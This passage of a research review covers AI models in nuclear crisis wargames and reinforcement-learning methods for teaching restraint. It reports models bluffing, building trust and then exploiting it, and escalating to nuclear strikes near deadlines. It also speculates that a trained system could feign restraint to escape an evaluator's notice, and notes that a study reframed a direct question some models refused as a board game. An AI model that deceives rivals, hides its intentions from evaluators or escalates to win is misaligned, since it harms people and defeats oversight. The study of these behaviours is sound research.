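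No player chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest option used was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. In *Shall we play a game?*, his blog post on the results, Payne (2026) writes that losing models "escalated or died trying". He suggests in the paper that escalating may be easier for a model to learn in training than giving in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

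Payne's briefings offer a simpler explanation. He told the players in one scenario that backing down would cause their allies to defect. In another, the side with less territory at the deadline would lose everything, and in a third, defeat would mean prison or death for the country's leaders. All seven scenarios describe backing down or falling short as a serious defeat, and none offers anything in return for a concession. The players therefore had little reason to think losing was acceptable.

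Nuclear threats rarely made a rival hold back. After a player chose an action at 125 or above, its rival de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. Actual tactical strikes worked even less often, although Payne gives the figure as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats, about seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to act on them. Its rivals noticed, and in one game Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered" because it had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice.

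Claude's announcements were misleading in a different way. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that models tend to use nuclear weapons against each other in abstract scenarios but argues that this is little guide to how real conflicts would escalate. This is a fair criticism of the simulation as a forecast, but it matters less if the question is whether a model can hold back when a game gives it reasons to attack.

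### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

The deadlines changed who won. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 per cent in its six open-ended games to 75 per cent in its eight games with deadlines. Its median peak, the highest level it reached in a typical game, rose from 175 to 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the open-ended games and in all eight with deadlines. Claude's median peak was around 850 in both conditions.

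In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 and needed five for a knockout. GPT-5.2 had failed to act on an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won by knockout. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Gemini had expected a purely conventional attack.

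GPT-5.2's written reasons fit the pattern. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind and had "no future turn to recover". It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous, but the alternative as certain defeat. It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, even with only twelve games. If deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the eight deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. The cause is less clear because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

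Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers during training. Raters tend to prefer answers that avoid harm, which could teach a model to avoid escalation even when escalation would win. He thinks this training sets a high threshold that enough pressure can overcome. GPT-5.2 kept some caution even under pressure, never choosing strategic war and describing its strikes on turn 19 as "strictly limited to military targets". But Payne has no access to OpenAI's training, so he can't show that human feedback was the cause.

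Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's restraint was conditional. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have called it the safest of the three models.

### What a learner might take from this game

Payne did not train the models on his game, so they learned nothing lasting from winning or losing. Still, his rules and results suggest what a system would learn if it were trained on the game with victory as its only reward. The study did not test this, so the rest of this argument is inference.

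The territory rule favours escalation because, on any one turn, a player gains more ground or loses less by choosing a more escalatory action, whatever its rival does. Combat wears down both sides' forces, which offsets some of this advantage. Another rule is that a threat to destroy cities gains only as much ground as a lesser nuclear threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon. This gives a player who wants its biggest threats to gain more ground a reason to use a nuclear weapon first.

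Under the rules, a player who concedes loses ground and gets nothing in return unless the rival also eases off. Surrender ends the game in defeat, so a player rewarded only for victory never gains by it. The victory conditions also don't count deaths, so winning after a series of nuclear strikes is worth as much as winning after a few border skirmishes.

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in its four open-ended games against other models, and it lost all of them. Training that rewarded only victory would therefore probably discourage restraint.

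A system trained on the deadline games could learn to use restraint as cover for a late strike. If rivals judge a player by its recent behaviour, as these did, a long quiet spell makes them less wary and the strike more effective. The system would look peaceful for most of the game, so an evaluator who stopped watching on turn 18 would see no cause for concern.

Four games are too few to support a firm inference, and GPT-5.2 may have lost partly because it kept underestimating its rivals' aggression. Restraint also did not always fail. In one deadline game, Claude opened against Gemini by returning to pre-crisis positions, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude eventually won, though only by escalating gradually later. A designer could also change the reward by adding a large enough penalty for nuclear strikes.

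The choice of opponent would also matter. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and ended with the sides less than half a point apart. Two learners that started out like this might stay at peace for a long time. But exploration would eventually lead one of them to escalate against a rival that didn't respond, and the reward for winning would reinforce the attack.

### Where does the escalation come from?

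One proposed source of the models' escalation is their training text. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to de-escalate a war or accept losing one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Training on this material would expose a model to many arguments for escalating but few for stopping.

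Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, has a similar suspicion. According to The Decoder, she compared the models to Curtis LeMay, a famously aggressive American Cold War general. Her team thinks the training data is the underlying cause, but she also said they don't really know why the models understand escalation better than de-escalation.

Panda and Reddie acknowledge that their explanation is uncertain, and they did not test it. They also attribute to Payne the idea that human feedback makes models escalate, but he argues in his paper that it probably made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

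In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games rather than from the models. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely. There were some nuclear demonstrations, but both sides avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides still found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

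This suggests that the models escalated when the game gave one side something to win, rather than from a general tendency to start wars. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results can't show which explanation is right. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the missing goals and the free choice of moves, and they don't know which mattered.

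Payne's results provide some support for each side. Different models played very different games from the same briefing. In his scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini peaked at 850 in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went above 125 in 40 turns. The rules were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The stories clearly mattered too. Claude justified one strategic threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and the instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Gemini chose strategic war in a scenario where Payne had told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

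A game's rules can also explain why a model holds back. *Age of LLM* (2026) tests models in a two-player strategy game in which neither side sees the whole map. No losing model launched a missile pre-emptively, even when it had a working silo. This may have been sensible, because a launch that missed would still end the game. The researchers first described their results as a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that description after finding that the gap was "largely mechanical".

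League and Dawson report one observation that fits the training-text explanation better than their own. In their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to its situation. A model could likewise escalate a nuclear crisis by repeating the pattern most familiar from its training text.

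The two explanations are compatible. A model may fight because of its goal, and the texts it was trained on may shape how it fights. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to keep the game fixed and change which associations the model draws on.

### A strike nobody can answer

Touchent (2026) did something close to this in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* by changing the language. A model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. The first nine rounds are scripted. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins, and Beta cannot retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or morality.

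Touchent tested three positions. In the first, Alpha is losing badly and can win only by launching. In the second, the sides are level, and launching guarantees a win while other pressure might not. In the third, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win whether or not it launches. Each model faced each position 30 times in each language. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model launched, with the English figure first and the Japanese second.

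| | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

Four more models, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in at least two thirds of runs in every position and language.

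Beta can't retaliate, so deterrence can't explain why a model held back. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English or Japanese runs, even though launching would have guaranteed victory. But its restraint was conditional, since it launched in 90 per cent of English runs when that was the only way to win.

GPT-5.2's results seem surprising given its caution in Payne's open-ended games. It may have held back in those games partly because its rivals could strike back, which Beta can't do. The timing may also matter, because Touchent's decision always comes in the final round and GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive near Payne's deadlines. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

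To find out how language affected launches, Touchent put Sonnet in the winning position and told it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, it launched in 80 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 7 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Most of the effect therefore came from the language of the reasoning. A bad translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

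Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though it would have won without launching. This is another case in which more explicit reasoning led to less restraint. In a typical English answer, Sonnet argued that launching removed all remaining uncertainty at no risk. In Japanese, it wrote that there was no reason to incur the "moral cost" of using nuclear weapons, an idea that does not appear in the prompt.

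Moral language was also associated with restraint in the English runs. Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral words, and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. This doesn't show that the words changed the decision, because Touchent chose the list of words after reading the answers, and a model that has already decided on restraint might add moral reasons afterwards.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons with their victims much more closely than English ones do, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check this. If Touchent is right, the results support Panda and Reddie, because the behaviour changed while the goal and the rules stayed the same. Five of the nine models showed little or no effect, though four of those launched so often that there was little room for one. All nine were told to win, so the differences between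 them also show that a game's goal is not enough to predict what a model will do.

The game format may have removed some restraint. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

### Asking the same question five times

In a broader study by Jensen and colleagues, two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about how far to escalate a crisis, and the rest were about arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country in charge and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers.

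In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. In Payne's games, the older Claude Sonnet 4 had reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 12 of 14 games. The two versions may differ, but the tasks were also different, because Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation with no score, while Payne's models had to keep responding to a rival that was trying to beat them.

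The benchmark also gives some evidence on what triggers escalation. One version added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for only three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Adding this language alone therefore didn't reproduce Payne's results. But the sentences didn't give the models a goal of winning, so this isn't a test of League and Dawson's hypothesis.

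Changing the country that the models advised made a bigger difference. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may come from their training texts, but Jensen and colleagues point out that it could also be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned the country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

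To check whether a fixed menu leads models to choose more forceful actions, the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. Across all four subjects, models used it to propose 40 alternatives. For 28 of these, at least one of two reviewers found a close match with the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were milder or more cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. The fixed menu may therefore make models look slightly less restrained than they are, but it doesn't seem to account for much of the escalation, at least in single decisions.

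The models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Shuffling the options each time may have caused some of this variation, though the models did not strongly favour any position on the list. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

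With this much variation, a handful of games can't show whether a model is aggressive or a particular rule made it so. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single scenario with one fixed version of one model. The runs would vary whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether it sets its own goal or is given one. If the model escalated only when the game supplied the goal, the earlier results would reflect the design of the studies more than the models.

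## Restraint from sources other than reward

When a language model holds back in a wargame, it is hard to tell whether it learned to do so from reward or from human writing. Researchers have had clearer results with smaller systems that learn from reward. They added human examples, concern for other players or a fixed limit, and looked at what changed.

### Human examples

Much of this work uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One unit usually can't dislodge another without help, so players need allies, although only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

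Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87 per cent of the available score over 26 games against top human players. But in the full game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, averaged 11.0 per cent, below an equal share of 14.3 per cent. A lone SearchBot averaged 1.1 per cent against six DORAs.

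DORA did badly even among copies of itself from a separate training run. The lone player averaged 7.5 per cent in one pairing and 3.2 per cent in the other. Players who attack together have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and there are many equally good ways to do this. Self-play settles on one of them, and nothing in the process favours the one that people use. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which needs to follow human custom instead of its own solution.

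DORA also fought too much. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which program they were watching. One wrote that it "routinely picked fights in theaters it had no business being in". Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once and didn't account for them turning against it. DORA had only played copies of itself, so it had no chance to learn how people respond to an attack.

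Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, keeps a program close to human play while still letting it improve. They first train a neural network on human games to predict how often people choose each action in a given position. The program then chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

h(a) × exp(Q(a)/k)

where h(a) is the human frequency, Q(a) is the expected reward and k is the weight on imitation. Suppose people attack 10 per cent of the time in some position, and attacking is worth 1 point more than holding back:

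| Weight on imitation (k) | How often the program attacks |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% |

The formula comes from subtracting a penalty from the expected reward. The penalty is k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If people attack 10 per cent of the time and the program always attacks, the divergence is about 2.3. With k = 1, always attacking gains 1 point but incurs a penalty of 2.3. With k = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.23, so the program attacks nearly every time.

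In theory, if people never take an action, h(a) is zero and the program never takes it either, however much reward it would bring. But a neural network rarely estimates a frequency of exactly zero. If it estimates that people attack one time in a million, and k is 0.1, the program becomes as likely to attack as to hold back once attacking is worth about 1.4 points more than holding back.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

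Bakhtin and colleagues used an extended version of piKL to train Diplodocus, then tested it in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA ranked 32nd with 13 per cent. Diplodocus clearly did better against human players than DORA did, but the margins of error (about 4 points for each version of Diplodocus) are too wide to prove that it is better than the best people.

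Another program began training with networks that had learned from human games, but nothing kept it close to human play afterwards, and it drifted away.

Diplodocus uses human examples mainly to predict other players. When it plans, it models the other players with weights on imitation from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a weight of only 0.0001. At that weight, if people hold back nine times as often as they attack, Diplodocus is equally likely to do either when attacking adds 0.02 percentage points to its expected score. Human play also influences which moves it considers, but much of its restraint is probably deterred restraint, which arises because it predicts that other players will respond as people do.

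The experts' comments fit this reading. One praised a version of Diplodocus for leaving alone weak allies whose centres it could easily have taken, but said that in other games it picked fights with everyone. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert called Zijlstra recalls playing Austria while Diplodocus played Italy. Early in the game, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position.

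*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an AI that plays the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its human opponents.

The Cicero paper describes a situation in which Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England, and shows what Cicero does after three different replies. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will probably withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses angrily, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but asks Cicero to abandon two important positions, Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves its armies in place to defend. Cicero therefore holds back when it predicts that the other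 side will too, and limits what it would lose if it is wrong.

Human examples did not make Cicero a great diplomat, though. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but mostly through tactics, and it was less persuasive than the human players. They also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other with different abilities to communicate. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

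### Half an hour of driving

A small number of human examples can have a large effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train programs to drive simulated cars. A program got 1 point when its car reached its destination and lost 1 when the car collided or left the road. Some programs also got a penalty for departing from a model of human driving.

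In tests, each program drove among recorded human drivers. With reward alone, the program caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenarios. Adding a penalty based on only 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7 per cent. The remaining collisions were also less severe. About 23 per cent of the reward-only program's collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2 per cent for a program trained with human data.

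From the human data, the cars learned to yield at junctions, keep a greater distance and stop cutting in. They also took longer to arrive, averaging 64 steps instead of 38. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the first program's haste to discounting, which favours early rewards, whereas people usually try to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

The recorded drivers couldn't react to the program's car, so the test doesn't show how the program would drive in real traffic. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the programs trained with human data still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. The comparison is still useful because all the programs had the same reward for driving. Copying people, like asking a mentor for help, can teach a program caution without it having to have every accident first.

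### Concern for others

A designer can also make a program's reward depend on how others fare. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If there are N players and player i receives a reward of r_i, that player's satisfaction is

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Each sum covers all the other players j. The α term penalizes having less than others (roughly envy), and the β term penalizes having more (roughly guilt).

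In the land game, guilt can produce restraint even if the rival is helpless. A player who seizes the land from a rival that accepts gets 1, and the rival gets −1, so the gap between them is 2. Guilt subtracts β times this gap, so seizing is worth 1 − 2β. If β is above one half, the player does better by leaving the land alone, whatever the chance that the rival will fight.

Envy can do the opposite. Suppose the rival starts 4 points ahead and α is 5. Seizing the land gains the player 1 point and narrows the gap from 4 to 2, together worth 11. A fight still costs the player 10, because both sides lose the same amount and the gap stays at 4. The rival now has to fight more than 52 per cent of the time to deter the player, instead of 9 per cent. A designer who adds concern for equality could therefore make a losing player more dangerous.

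Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested both penalties in two video games, each with five learners. Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which rewards count for less the older they are.

In Harvest, players pick apples from a shared orchard much like the one in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Every player would rather pick apples while someone else cleans. In both games, players can fire a beam that fines whoever it hits.

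Learners with no concern for others did badly in both games. Guilt worked well in Cleanup if enough players had it, but helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup, but it helped a lot in Harvest, even when only one of the five players had it, because that player fined those who took too many apples.

The two penalties therefore led to different kinds of restraint. A player with guilt holds back because taking more than others lowers its own reward. An envious player produces deterred restraint in the players around it, who hold back to avoid its fines.

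Hughes and colleagues think guilt and fines work partly because they come early. The harm from overharvesting appears long after the apples are gone, so a learner may never connect it to the overharvesting. Guilt or a fine lowers the learner's reward almost immediately.

Later studies tried other forms of concern for others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each learner a preferred balance between its own reward and everyone else's. Learners trained in groups with mixed preferences did better, and coped better with new situations, than those trained in uniform groups. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let an evolutionary process choose the added reward rather than setting it by hand. This produced cooperation too, but only when the process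 had the right structure, because selecting for individual success also favours selfish players.

All these methods require observing the other players' rewards. In a game, those rewards are numbers in the program. A real rival's losses are harder to measure, and the rival may have good reason to exaggerate them.

### A fixed limit

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward separate from a second quantity, usually called the cost. The designer decides what counts as a cost, such as a collision or a fight, and sets a limit d on the expected cost. The learner tries to maximise its expected reward without exceeding that limit.

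A common way to do this is to charge a penalty of λ for each unit of cost and adjust λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost of the learner's recent behaviour and η is a small step size. The penalty rises while C is above the limit and falls while C is below it.

Suppose the rival in the land game fights 5 per cent of the time, so seizing the land is worth 0.45 on average. The designer counts each fight as a cost of 1 and limits the average cost to 0.01 per game. At first λ is zero and the program always seizes the land. Its average cost is 0.05, which is above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 9, the penalty for seizing outweighs the gain and the program stops. The cost then drops to zero, so λ falls. Over time, λ settles around 9 and the program seizes the land in about one game out of five, which brings the average cost to the limit.

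The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as Wang and Soatto had to in their wargame. Setting a limit is often easier, because people tend to have a clearer idea of how many accidents they would tolerate than of how many points to deduct for each one.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared such methods on simulated robots that had to complete tasks while avoiding hazards. Learners with no limit earned the most reward but ran into hazards far more often. Those with an adjustable penalty stayed close to the limit and earned less. A more sophisticated method, designed to respect the limit throughout training, often failed to do so. The limit was an average of 25 units of cost per episode, so even robots that stayed within it still ran into hazards.

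A limit on average cost does not forbid a disaster. Suppose a war has a cost of 1,000 and some policy starts one war per 100,000 games on average. Its average cost is 0.01 per game, which meets any limit of 0.01 or higher. Over a million games, it would start about ten wars. Under such a limit, one war also counts the same as 1,000 minor clashes with a cost of 1 each.

The designer could raise the cost of a war or lower the limit, but any limit above zero permits some chance of war. A limit of zero rules out war only if the learner can tell which actions risk one. The learner estimates the cost from experience, so if no war happens during training, the estimate stays at zero. λ then never rises from its starting value of zero, and the learner trains as if there were no limit.

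The alternative is to remove the dangerous action altogether, as the Stratego program's designers did when they stopped it from chasing the same piece indefinitely. This works for any action the designer can identify beforehand. But a program that can't launch missiles might still start a war with a blockade, and the designer would have to foresee that too.

### Are these only more reward?

Guilt, penalties for unusual moves and penalties for fighting are all represented as numbers that a program tries to increase or reduce. Cicero even chooses its final action by adding a bonus for human likeness to the expected reward. So perhaps reward was enough, and the designers had only left something out of it.

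Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a broad version of this idea in *Reward Is Enough*. They propose that intelligence and related abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that seeks food, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. In their view, a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire such abilities because they bring more reward. The proposal does not imply that the learner would also acquire restraint, and one of the social skills they mention is bluffing about where the nuts are.

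*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, objects to combining all goals into a single number. It quotes Silver, Singh and colleagues' claim that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues prefer to keep several rewards separate, partly because people's priorities change and partly because weighting the goals can't produce some compromises.

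An invented example shows the problem with weights. Three policies score 10 for profit and 0 for safety, 4 for each, and 0 for profit and 10 for safety. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, while one of the extremes always scores at least 5. No choice of weights makes the compromise best, although a designer might well prefer it. (Tossing a coin between the extremes averages 5 for each goal, but every actual run would be completely unsafe or completely unprofitable.)

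The designer could still select the compromise with a single number by scoring each run by its lower total, which is 4 for the compromise and 0 for the extremes. The example is therefore an argument only against adding up weighted scores.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, studies the standard form of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. It proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind. It also gives efficient methods for checking whether a particular task can be expressed and, if so, finding a suitable reward.

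A rule of fairness is one example. Suppose a program meets its northern neighbour and then its southern one, and may seize land from both or from neither. If both permitted policies earn the highest possible reward, then seizing and holding back must be equally good with each neighbour. Seizing from only one then earns just as much, so the reward can't rule it out.

The problem disappears if the program's description of its situation records what it did to the first neighbour, because the reward can then depend on that. Using several rewards at once can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't choose at random, some collection of rewards singles out that set.

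The land-game program with a limit is another case, because its best policy is to seize the land one time in five. With an ordinary reward, the best policy in that position would be to seize always or never, or else every frequency would be equally good. No fixed penalty for fighting would make one in five the single best policy.

An absolute prohibition is even harder to express as a reward. If a war subtracts a million points and an attack gains one, a learner should attack whenever the chance of war is below about one in a million. A larger penalty only lowers that threshold. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must satisfy before a reward can express them. One is continuity, which implies that a gain can outweigh a small enough chance of a terrible result. Someone who would refuse any risk of nuclear war, whatever the benefit, violates this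 condition. In practice, a large penalty may be close enough to a prohibition if the learner never faces extremely small risks.

Designers can probably write most of the restraint they want into a reward, but a learner wouldn't necessarily find it unaided. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play project that produced careful, natural driving with nine separately adjusted reward terms. That reward worked only because people had worked out what to put in it. Half an hour of human examples supplied much of the same information. Silver, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how much experience a learner would need.

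### Why people have not used nuclear weapons

If programs are to learn restraint from people, it matters what restrains people. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and political scientists disagree about why.

Nina Tannenwald (2007) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence can't fully explain nuclear restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither opponent had any. She thinks leaders increasingly came to see using them as wrong in itself. Some of her best evidence comes from leaders who resented this constraint. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

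Leaders in the same history also often weighed the practical consequences of using nuclear weapons. Before the 1991 war, Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. They found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Leaders also worried about Soviet or Chinese reactions and about encouraging other countries to use such weapons later. A leader with these doubts might hold back even without a taboo against nuclear use.

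In a survey, researchers can change the military advantage of nuclear weapons and keep everything else the same. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) showed Americans an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. Different groups read different estimates of how well the conventional strike would work.

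| Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Chance that a nuclear strike succeeds | People who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 90% | 39% |
| 45% | 90% | 51% |

Most people avoided nuclear weapons when the weapons had no advantage, so there is some aversion to them. An absolute taboo would have kept the last column low in every row. Press and colleagues conclude that the public cares far more about military usefulness than about a taboo. Opponents of nuclear use seemed to worry mainly that it might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to deterred restraint.

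Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested a much larger attack in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and the United States invades, but the invasion stalls. The president can continue the ground war, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | People who preferred it to the ground war |
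|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

About 60 per cent said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced the share who preferred the strike by only 8 points. The first and third rows have the same death toll, so the 11-point gap between them roughly measures the effect of people's dislike of nuclear weapons as such, which is real but small.

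Later surveys mostly confirm that many people would support nuclear use, but show that the level of support depends on how researchers ask. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that, as in the United States, substantial numbers of people in Britain, France and Israel supported nuclear strikes that had a military advantage. *Still Taboo?* (Koch and Wells, 2021) found less support when the effects on victims were described vividly. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated the conventional-bombing part of the Iran survey. It argues that Americans take the rule against attacking civilians more seriously than the original results suggest, especially when a survey prompts them to think about it.

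Members of the public also don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and their survey answers have no consequences. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts played the leaders. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that the surveys may overstate how readily a real government would use them. The records don't establish whether morality or calculation made the players reluctant, since they discussed both.

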